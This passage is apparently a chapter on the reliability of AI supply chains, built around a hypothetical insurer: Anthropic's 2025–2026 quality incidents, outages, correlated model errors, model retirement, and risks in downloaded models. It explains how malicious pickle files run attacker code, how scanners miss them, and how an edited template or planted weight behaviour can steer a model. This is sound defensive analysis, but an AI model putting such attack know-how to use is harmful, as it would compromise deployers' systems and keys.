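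The first was a routing error. From 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which accidentally sent many more ordinary requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

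The damage was uneven across users and suppliers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

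The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so a reply to an English prompt might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault arose in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips. Claude picks each token from among the most probable ones, and because the model is too big for one chip, several chips have to work together to identify them. Claude computed the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler sometimes switched part of the calculation to 32-bit numbers because that ran faster. Parts of the system could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped altogether.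 Anthropic noticed one form of this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

On 26 August 2025 its engineers deployed code to fix the mismatch in precision. They believed that this removed the root cause, so they also removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain combinations of model settings and batch size (the number of requests that the chips process together), the method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change whether the bug appeared.

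Suppose the hosted model is copying a sum from a letter and assigns 96% probability to the right digit, 3% to one wrong digit, and 1% to everything else. If the top token, the right digit, drops out, the program picks from the remaining 4%, and the wrong digit's chance rises from 3% to 0.03 / 0.04 = 75%.

Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

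### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Anthropic had tested these changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released them to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still be right. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look like random noise. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading the conversations that contained the examples they needed.

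Anthropic also admits to relying too heavily on noisy evaluations, which can hide a fault that affects only a small share of requests. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 80% right. By chance alone, its score on a fresh set of questions will typically be about 13 above or below 800. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, about eight questions are affected. Even if the model got all eight wrong, its score would fall by less than the normal variation.

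A rate of 16% would have been much easier to detect, but only in a test whose requests went through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch problems such as the routing error.

Pinning an exact version of Sonnet 4 would not have protected a deployer from these faults. Anthropic now states on its page about model names that the weights behind a name never change, but that the router, the safety classifiers and the logic that picks tokens may. If a previously stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic says the most likely cause is an update to this infrastructure.

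### March and April 2026: changes in the product around the model

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the next round of complaints to a different source: three changes in Claude Code. Two of them show how a product can get worse while its model stays the same and works properly. The changes also affected Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies use to build agents, but not the API.

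On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because on high the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. They could raise the setting themselves, but most left it at medium. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and said that lowering the default had been the wrong trade-off.

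On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make resuming old sessions cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also made the system reprocess text it could otherwise have reused, which Anthropic thinks is why some customers reached their usage limits so fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

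Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. The line was meant to make Opus 4.7, a wordy new model, more concise. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure what each did, and found that this line lowered performance on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. They took it out on 20 April.

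Anthropic's testing didn't prevent any of the three problems, for a different reason each time. Tests of the change to reasoning effort had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and Anthropic misjudged which of the two its users cared about. The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test because it appeared only in sessions that had gone stale. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic had tested the prompt for weeks without seeing any decline, but its set of evaluations was too narrow. Many employees were also using a different build from the one customers had, and Anthropic now wants more of them to use the public one.

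Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models. But it knowingly chose a default that made Claude Code a little less capable, so the statement is true only if "model" means the weights and the software that serves them, not the product, and users don't make that distinction. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who suspected that old reasoning was deleted to save money. Outsiders can't verify that motive, but they did have some evidence of the decline. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. InfoQ notes that the postmortem doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, though the symptoms are consistent with it.

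If the insurer's program called the API directly, with its own prompt and effort setting, the three changes would not have affected it. If the team had built the assistant on the Agent SDK, all three could have. A user quoted by InfoQ explains that this would be worse than using Claude Code by hand, because a person notices a drop in quality and corrects for it, while in an automated pipeline the drop may stay hidden until several tasks later.

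### What outsiders can check

Nearly everything known about these two episodes comes from Anthropic. To measure how much providers disclose in general, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21). They also scored, on a few separate questions, seven hosts such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI that serve models from several companies.

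The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, notice periods and safety evaluations. Yes-or-no questions score 0 or 1, numerical questions, such as days of notice, score 0 to 3, and list questions score one point per item. The nine providers averaged 16.4 out of a possible 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8.

One person scored the providers, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the providers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. A gap of a point or two between companies therefore means little. The total also combines items of very different importance, so a long notice period can earn more points than a link between a model and its safety tests. A low score shows only that a company publishes little, and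 the company may still change its models carefully.

All nine providers use model names that include a version or date, but only five document a name that customers can pin, and only two publish which snapshot each alias currently points to. Seven publish numerical safety test results, but none of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they get through the API is the one the company tested.

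OpenAI documented GPT-5 thoroughly, in a forty-page safety report that covers models called `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. But the report doesn't state which of the tested models, if any, is the snapshot offered in the API as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Anthropic comes closest to linking the tested model to the released one, since its report on Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But some of that report's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers also have to trust the provider that the model name in an API reply is accurate. Outsiders can run statistical tests on the replies to detect a change, but they can't tell from the tests which layer caused it.

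Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each deployed model with a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files change. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash, but Replicate can't accidentally update them under the old label.

Contracts can also restrict testing. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be interpreted as doing so. Cohere, which had the second-highest score for disclosure, forbids it outright. The other five prohibit using the service to develop competing products. An insurer checking how well a model reads its letters is hardly doing that, but a rival laboratory faces a real risk. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and benchmarking was one of Anthropic's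 concerns, according to press reports.

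## Outages, withdrawn models and failures shared by many products

A hosted model can also stop answering. Suppose the claims assistant needs five things to handle a letter: the insurer's own server, its policy database, the machine that runs the search model, the hosted model, and the payment service. If each works 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, the chance that all five are working at a given moment is

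0.995⁵ ≈ 0.975.

Each of the five parts is down for less than four of the roughly 730 hours in a month, but the insurer's assistant is down for about 18. When failures are rare, adding up the separate downtimes gives nearly the same answer (5 × 0.5% = 2.5%). Even if all five suppliers deliver the 99.5% they promise, the assistant works only about 97.5% of the time.

### How often hosted models go down

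The big providers publish their uptime over the past 90 days. The figures in the table come from Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), Anthropic's status page (2026) on two dates, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. The last column converts each percentage into hours.

| Service | 90 days up to | Uptime | Hours down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Late April 2026 | 99.05% | 20.5 |
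| Claude API | 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 |
| Claude API | 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 11.7 |
| Claude API | 4 September 2026 | 99.5% | 10.8 |
| OpenAI's APIs | 4 September 2026 | 99.94% | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT | 4 September 2026 | 99.64% | 7.8 |
| Claude's website | 4 September 2026 | 99.4% | 13.0 |

An uptime of 99.5% is a fair guess for a hosted model, though OpenAI's APIs did much better. In autumn 2025, Runtime's *As AI adoption surges, AI uptime remains a big problem* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had struggled to stay above 99% over the previous year, while the three biggest cloud companies had averaged about 99.97% in 2024. Venkat Venkataramani of OpenAI said that the main difficulty was the speed of growth, and that AI chips are "flaky" compared with ordinary processors. Todd Underwood of Anthropic said that each model has to run on its own arrangement of chips, so engineers can't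 simply spread the work over more machines.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as being down. Providers average over all their models and customers, so an error that affects a few requests barely lowers the figure. The monitoring company Pulsetic counts a service as down whenever its status page shows any open incident. By that measure, ChatGPT was up for only 73% of a 90-day period in autumn 2026 and Claude for 80%. That measure is far too harsh, since most of ChatGPT's incidents were minor, but for a team whose requests all go to the faulty model, it might be more accurate than the provider's average.

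User complaints suggest that AI services are failing more often. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* summarises a study of Americans' reports to the website Downdetector about four AI services. The study counted days on which a service got more than ten times its usual number of reports, and found six in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Its user base was growing fast, and more users send more reports, so the count probably exaggerates the fall in reliability.

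Many outages begin with a deliberate change. On 14 July 2026, an engineering change at OpenAI overloaded a small group of servers by sending them far more of ChatGPT's web traffic than intended. For about 40 minutes, some people couldn't load the site or sign in. According to OpenAI (2026), its safeguards did not prevent the overload.

### Common causes

An insurer worried about outages might sign up with a second provider and switch to it when the first is down. If each is down 0.5% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. But the two providers may rent machines from the same cloud company, or the insurer may reach both through the same gateway library. A fault in that company or library could then cut the insurer off from both providers at once. A single event that makes several supposedly separate parts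 fail together is called a common-cause failure.

Reliability engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. If each part is down for a fraction *q* of the time, the model attributes a share *β* of that downtime to causes that hit all the parts at once, and the rest to causes that hit only one:

*P*(both down) = ((1 − *β*)*q*)² + *βq*

With *q* = 0.005 and *β* = 0.1, this gives 0.0045² + 0.0005 ≈ 0.052%, or about four and a half hours a year. That is about twenty times what it would be if all failures were independent, even though nine tenths of each provider's failures are. The shared term *βq* makes up 96% of the result. Adding a third provider exposed to the same common cause would lower the result only to 0.050%, while halving *β* would lower it to 0.027%. The insurer would therefore do better to look for what its two providers have in common than to pay for a third.

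When a system needs all its parts to work, however, common causes of failure reduce its downtime. If the five parts of the claims assistant always failed together, the assistant would be down 0.5% of the time instead of 2.5%. Running everything with one cloud company can therefore mean fewer outages in total, but no part can then take over when another fails.

*β* is hard to estimate because joint outages are rare and outsiders seldom learn the causes. Sometimes the cause is clear, as it was on 20 October 2025, when a fault in the system that lets programs find one of Amazon's cloud databases led to more than 315,000 reports on Downdetector. The IEEE blog uses this outage to illustrate how a cloud failure can spread to AI services.

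The outages of 3 September 2026 are harder to interpret. ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed within a few hours, which Walker (2026) called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Grok's trouble began at 13:30 UTC. The main Claude incident ran from 13:26 to 16:16, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI attributed its trouble to a routing error that lasted from about 14:43 to 15:17, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

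The Claude and Grok outages may well have had the same cause. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners". *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had rented Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month. But Anthropic mentioned only an "infrastructure issue" and named no supplier, and nobody has confirmed a link. Some press coverage blamed Microsoft's cloud for all three outages, but Notebookcheck found no matching incident in Microsoft's records.

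Chance is hard to rule out as the explanation for 3 September, because the outages were partial and partial outages are common. On Pulsetic's count, open incidents at ChatGPT and Claude would coincide about 5% of the time even if they were unrelated. Simultaneous complete outages would suggest a shared cause much more strongly, since three independent services that were each down 0.5% of the time would all be down together for about four seconds a year. OpenAI's notice also listed only parts of ChatGPT and its coding agent, so an insurer that used the APIs of both OpenAI and Anthropic might have kept access to one of them throughout.

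### Models that are wrong together

Two models can both be running and still give wrong answers. Suppose the insurer has a second model read every letter, and sends the claim to a person if the two models' sums differ. Each model misreads 1% of the 50,000 letters a year. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same letter about five times a year. If a tenth of each model's mistakes come from letters that mislead both, the beta-factor formula gives 54 letters that both misread. The comparison still catches these letters unless both models produce the same wrong sum.

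Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often that happens. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other, Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions that both got wrong. The answers matched 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random guessing among the wrong options would give 13%, and 60% of the time on Helm, where it would give 33%. If the insurer's models behaved like those on Helm, about 32 of the 54 letters that both misread would pass the check.

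Choosing models from different companies helped less than one would expect. On Helm, two models from the same company matched only 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more. The expected match rate rose by 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One likely reason is that good models get the easy questions right, and the ones they still miss tend to have a tempting wrong option. Some answers marked wrong may also be right. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) lists mistakes in the answer key and training on similar text among the possible causes of shared errors.

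Some pairs of models do differ. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks. The deviations of one group were highly correlated (0.90 on average, where 1 is a perfect match), but those of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12. An insurer could look for such a pair but would have to test the models on its own letters, because two models that differ on one kind of task may agree on another.

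Voting among many models also helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared errors also limit the benefit of averaging numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error* tested small models on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. If the models' biases were independent, averaging 15 of them would shrink the bias by a factor of √15 ≈ 3.9. On four sets of questions, with between 8 and 15 models each, it shrank by factors of 1.00, 1.04, 1.65 and 1.00, where 1 means no improvement.

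Copies of a single model add even less. If *N* forecasters' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 forecasters. A simulated market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

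Models fail together partly because some cases are hard for all of them. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested models on the cooperative card game Hanabi, with three copies of a model judging the same teammate. Some teammates were harder to judge than others, which was enough to make all three copies wrong 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Combining different models removes the mistakes peculiar to one of them but doesn't make the hard cases easier. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 models in its pool got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong. That is 5.2%, twice the share predicted by a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models, though 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

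Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that the amount of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. If the baseline allows for hard questions, much of the apparent agreement may disappear. This is a strong objection to sweeping claims that all models behave alike. The insurer pays the wrong sum whether the models share a bias or the handwriting is illegible, but the remedy depends on the cause. A different model may correct a shared bias, while an illegible figure can only be settled by a person or a phone call to the policyholder.

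### Many firms relying on one model

Shared mistakes matter more when many firms make decisions about the same people. Researchers call heavy reliance on one model "algorithmic monoculture". As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan argued in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each firm separately and still leave society worse off once every firm uses it. If every insurer in a country buys the same fraud score, a person it wrongly marks as a risk can't escape the error by going to a competitor.

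Kim and colleagues simulated how shared models affect hiring. They had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and assumed that each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If all firms use the same model for the same job description, they all pick the same quarter, and the other 75% get no interviews however many firms there are. If 20 firms choose independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants get none. When each of the 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% still got none. So firms' decisions can be far from independent even when the market has many different models. The 20% isn't a measure of injustice, though, because some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and careful human recruiters would all have rejected them too.

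Peng and Garg, whose work Kim and colleagues discuss, argue that monoculture can benefit applicants on average. Firms still fill about the same number of jobs, and the applicants whom the shared model favours get several offers and can choose the one they like best. However, the gap widens between the applicants it favours and those it doesn't.

A shared supplier can also repair a fault for everyone at once. OpenAI's engineers ended the July outage by reversing one change at 5:18 p.m. California time, and service was back to normal about a minute later without customers having to do anything. When the flaw in Apache Struts became known in 2017, every organisation had to find and update its own copies, and Equifax missed some. Unlike a small insurer, a big supplier can also afford engineers who watch the system all night.

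This argument is strongest for outages, because everybody notices them and the supplier has a strong reason to fix them quickly, and weaker for wrong answers. If ten insurers use ten different fraud scores, a customer rejected by only one of them has grounds to complain, and the complaint may expose the fault. If all ten use the same score, they can all wrongly reject the same customer, and their agreement makes the error look like a correct result.

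### Retirement and loss of access

Pinning a hosted model works only as long as the provider keeps serving the pinned version, and providers retire old models to free chips for new ones. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025, announced in April that it would withdraw the model from the API, and did so on 14 July. A team that started using it immediately had it for less than five months, including three months' notice. Abraham and Bucknall include retirement policies in their scorecard. They also check whether the exact model named in a safety report is still available, because outsiders can't repeat tests on a model that nobody serves.

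Providers set a date for retiring a model, but they can also cut off one customer at short notice while continuing to serve the rest. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, from most of its direct access to Claude 3 models. Windsurf said it got less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic ended OpenAI's own access the following month. An insurer is unlikely to be caught in such a dispute, but the company that sells it a claims product might be.

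Providers also depend on suppliers who can withdraw. Elon Musk has said that SpaceX can end its computing deal with Anthropic early with enough notice, and that it might need the computing power back if supply becomes very tight, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026). SpaceX also owns Grok, which competes with Claude. The insurer has no contract with SpaceX and would probably learn of a withdrawal only when Claude became slower, more expensive or harder to get.

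Governments can cut off access for reasons that have nothing to do with the customer. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Later that year, as Beykou's commentary for RUSI recounts, the Dutch government moved to take control of the chipmaker Nexperia's European operation, China restricted exports of Nexperia's chips, and carmakers that had no part in the dispute ran into supply problems.

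### Chinese open-weight models and the House report

A downloaded model avoids many of these dangers. The Italian order applied to DeepSeek's service, so a company that had already downloaded DeepSeek's weights could keep running them on its own machines. This is one reason American firms have adopted Chinese open-weight models, though price seems to matter more.

Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated American companies' use of Chinese AI models in 2026. They began in April by sending letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). Slashdot noted in July that Cursor had built its Composer 2 model from Kimi, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot. A committee aide said the committees were also examining whether American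 firms had to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

The two Republican chairmen published their report on 20 November. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), they found that start-ups and large companies were adopting these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairmen called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

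The warning about removal is convincing, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of companies have copied, fine-tuned and built into products. That also protects those companies from being cut off. The security risk is harder to judge, because it depends on whether the weights contain something harmful that users can't detect. Calling a model "open" doesn't settle that. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) notes that the word covers everything from models released with their code and training data to models released as weights alone.

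| Event | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the deployer's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retires the model | The product must move to another | It keeps working |
| The developer cuts off the customer | Access ends, unless another host serves the model | It keeps working, but new versions may be unavailable |
| A government blocks the developer's service | Access ends | It keeps working |
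| A government bans use of the model | The deployer must stop | The deployer must stop |
| The machines fail | The provider repairs them | The deployer repairs them |
| Somebody finds a flaw in the model | The provider can correct it for everyone | Each deployer must replace its own copy |

If Congress adopted the chairmen's recommendation, an insurer with a federal contract could lose the right to use its search model under that contract, even though it would still have the model file on its disk.

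Running a model also takes skill. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open models and traced the main difficulties to the surrounding software, settings and deployment rather than to flaws in the models. The reports don't show how often such systems fail, so their reliability can't be compared with the 99.5% figure for a hosted model. A company can instead pay a host to run the open-weight model, but it is then exposed to that host's outages and silent updates. It can still move the same weights to another host or to its own machines.

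## What a downloaded model brings with it

The insurer's search model is a folder of files from Hugging Face. The largest file holds the weights. Smaller files specify how many layers the model has, how to split text into tokens, and what words to add around the user's own. Keeping the folder protects the insurer if the publisher withdraws the model or changes it without notice, but it also preserves any fault the files had when they were downloaded. A malicious weights file can run an attacker's code when a program opens it. A wrong supporting file can make a good model give bad answers. The weights themselves can contain a harmful behavior, learned by accident or planted on purpose, that appears only with certain letters.

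### Files that run code when a program opens them

Python programmers have long saved models in a format called pickle, which can store nearly any object a Python program creates. Some objects are too complicated to write down as plain data, so a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding them, and Python carries out those instructions as it opens the file. Qin, Li and colleagues explain in *DITTO* (2026) that the instructions can import existing code, call it, and alter objects already in memory. In a harmless model they reassemble the layers, but an attacker can use them to run any command, such as one that copies the insurer's access keys, before the model processes its first letter.

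The safetensors format removes this danger by storing only data. A safetensors file lists the name, shape and number type of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves, and has no place for instructions. The loading program can still have security flaws of its own. Ma and colleagues mention one in Keras, a machine-learning toolkit, that let attackers inject code. Some models also come with Python files that define their structure, and the loading program runs these if the user allows it. Harmful weights also work just as well in safetensors as in pickle.

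Pickle is still fairly common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories (folders that each hold a model and its related files) created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of the repositories. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM had published some of these repositories, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

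Hugging Face's own scanner had labelled 5,840 of the pickle files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned versions of YOLO, an image-recognition model, and used the ordinary Python function `getattr` to rebuild part of the model. The scanner flagged `getattr` because attackers can use it too. The researchers also inspected 685 pickle files with no scanner result and found them harmless.

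Anyone who counted "unsafe" labels in this sample would have reported 21 dangerous models when there were none. That is a good reason to distrust security companies' counts of malicious models unless somebody has checked the files. The hub could still contain malicious models, because the researchers didn't inspect the thousands of files labelled "safe" or "caution", and an attacker's new upload would seldom have 1,000 downloads a month. Some of the 92 malicious models in their test collection came from Hugging Face.

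Qin and colleagues then ran three widely used scanners on the 706 harmless files and nine malicious examples.

| Scanner | Share of files it could scan | False alarms among the harmless files it scanned |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan (used by Hugging Face) | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

None of the three scanners could scan seven of the malicious examples, because the packaging hid the pickle instructions from them. The toolkits that load models could still read those instructions. ModelScan scanned the other two examples and reported nothing wrong. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found a worse failure, in which Hugging Face gave two malicious files the final label "Safe" without checking them, because none of its scanners supported their format, Skops.

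False alarms matter more when malicious files are rare. Suppose one file in 10,000 is malicious and a hub scans 100,000 files. A scanner that catches all ten malicious files but wrongly flags 25% of the rest produces about 25,000 false alarms, or 2,500 for every malicious file. Nobody will investigate them all, and users soon learn to click past the warning.

Qin and colleagues built a better scanner, also called DITTO. It uses the toolkit's own loader to find the pickle instructions, then replays them without running the risky ones. It keeps only the steps connected to the risky ones and asks a language model whether these steps look like part of rebuilding a model. In one malicious file, only two of 258 steps mattered. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO missed no attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless models. If one file in 10,000 were malicious, that rate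 would still produce about 70 false alarms for each real one. Because a language model makes the final judgement, attackers also have something new to try to fool.

A restricted loader refuses any instruction that isn't on an approved list, so it doesn't need to determine whether a model is malicious. But harmless models sometimes need unusual instructions. Qin and colleagues report that one such loader, PickleBall, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 YOLO models.

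The insurer could more easily choose a model that comes in the safetensors format. More than 90% of the popular repositories contained no pickle files, so this rule would seldom exclude a model the insurer wanted.

### The tokenizer, the template and the settings

A model needs text converted into numbers. The tokenizer file splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, which the model uses to look up a row of weights. If the insurer combined the weights with a tokenizer from another model, the number for "pipe" might lead to the row for "Tuesday". The output would be nonsense, and someone would notice within minutes. A tokenizer that treats capital letters or accents slightly differently is harder to catch because most searches still work.

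The template adds fixed text around the user's words. Some search models, for instance, were trained on examples with "query:" before each search and "passage:" before each document. A program that omits these prefixes gets somewhat worse matches but no error message. A chat model's template may also insert a default system prompt when the program doesn't supply one.

These few words can make a large difference. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in a way that made it favor wolves. The system prompt during fine-tuning said that the model was ChatGPT. They then tested the same weights with three system prompts. With the ChatGPT prompt, 97.9% of the model's answers to questions about animals mentioned wolves. The share was 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt, which differs only in the names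 of the model and its maker, and 13.0% with an empty prompt.

A liking for wolves is harmless, and the researchers chose conditions that would show the effect. Still, a team that tests a model with one template and installs it with another hasn't tested the combination it installed. Anyone who can edit the template can also add instructions to every request without changing the weights.

### Conversion and lower precision

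Model weights usually come as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 8 billion of them takes up 16 gigabytes. Quantization, which means storing the weights at lower precision, can cut each one to 4 bits and the whole model to about 4 gigabytes, small enough for a much cheaper chip. A simple method divides the largest weight in a group by 7 to get a step size *s*, and stores each weight *w* as the nearest whole number of steps *q*:

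*q* = round(*w* / *s*)

When the model runs, it uses *s* × *q* in place of *w*. If the largest weight in a group of four is 0.84, the step size *s* is 0.12.

| Original weight | Stored number | Weight the model now uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 7 | 0.84 |
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.36 |
| −0.10 | −1 | −0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the search model scores passage A as half the first weight plus the second, and passage B as 0.9 times the first. Before quantization, A scores 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.31 = 0.730 and B scores 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756, so B ranks first. Quantization changes the second weight to 0.36, which raises A's score to 0.42 + 0.36 = 0.780 and moves it ahead of B, which still scores 0.756.

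In a real model, the rounding errors of many weights partly cancel, and most answers stay the same. The ones that change tend to be close calls, such as a choice between two policy clauses that match a letter almost equally well. One very large weight can do more damage. If the first weight in the group were 8.4, the step size would be 1.2 and the other three weights would all round to zero. Better methods protect against this by treating the most important weights separately.

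Ma and colleagues describe a quantized version of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, that sometimes returned nothing when a user asked it to write "this is a test". Another Llama model always complied, but it was not the full-precision version of the first, so the comparison is weak evidence that quantization caused the fault. The empty replies may have come from the serving software.

Converting a model from one toolkit's format to another doesn't have to involve rounding, but it can still go wrong if the converter puts a block of weights in the wrong place or leaves out the template. In either case, the published test results apply to the original files, not the converted copy. The insurer has already used the search model to turn thousands of policy passages into lists of numbers, so if it switches to a quantized copy, it should recompute those lists. Otherwise it will be comparing letters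 processed by the quantized copy with passages processed by the slightly different original.

### How a fault travels from the original model to the product

British insurers call damage from a burst pipe "escape of water". Suppose a laboratory trains a model on general web text, where "escape" mostly appears near words about prisons and fires. A second company fine-tunes it on questions from online shoppers and publishes it as a search model, which an insurer downloads for its assistant. A policyholder writes about a burst pipe, and the assistant fails to find the "escape of water" clause. The laboratory tested the model on general English and the second company tested it on shopping, so it could pass both sets of tests and still have the fault.

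The usual method of fine-tuning makes such inheritance easy to understand. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights *W*₀ unchanged and adds a small correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *B* and *A* are two narrow tables of learned numbers, *α* controls the size of the correction, and *r*, the rank, is the width of the tables. For a square block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights and a rank of 8, the original has about 16.8 million numbers and the correction has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training adjusts the correction only as far as the new examples require. If no example mentions escaping water, nothing in the training teaches the model to connect it with pipes. The insurer could fix this fault by fine-tuning on its own letters and clauses, but only if it knows the fault exists.

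Most of the models that Ma and colleagues traced were originals or one or two generations removed from an original. The deepest chain had 40 generations, and GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, had a chain of more than 15. Someone who deploys a model at the end of such a chain can hardly ask everyone who worked on the earlier models what they tested.

### Poisoned training data

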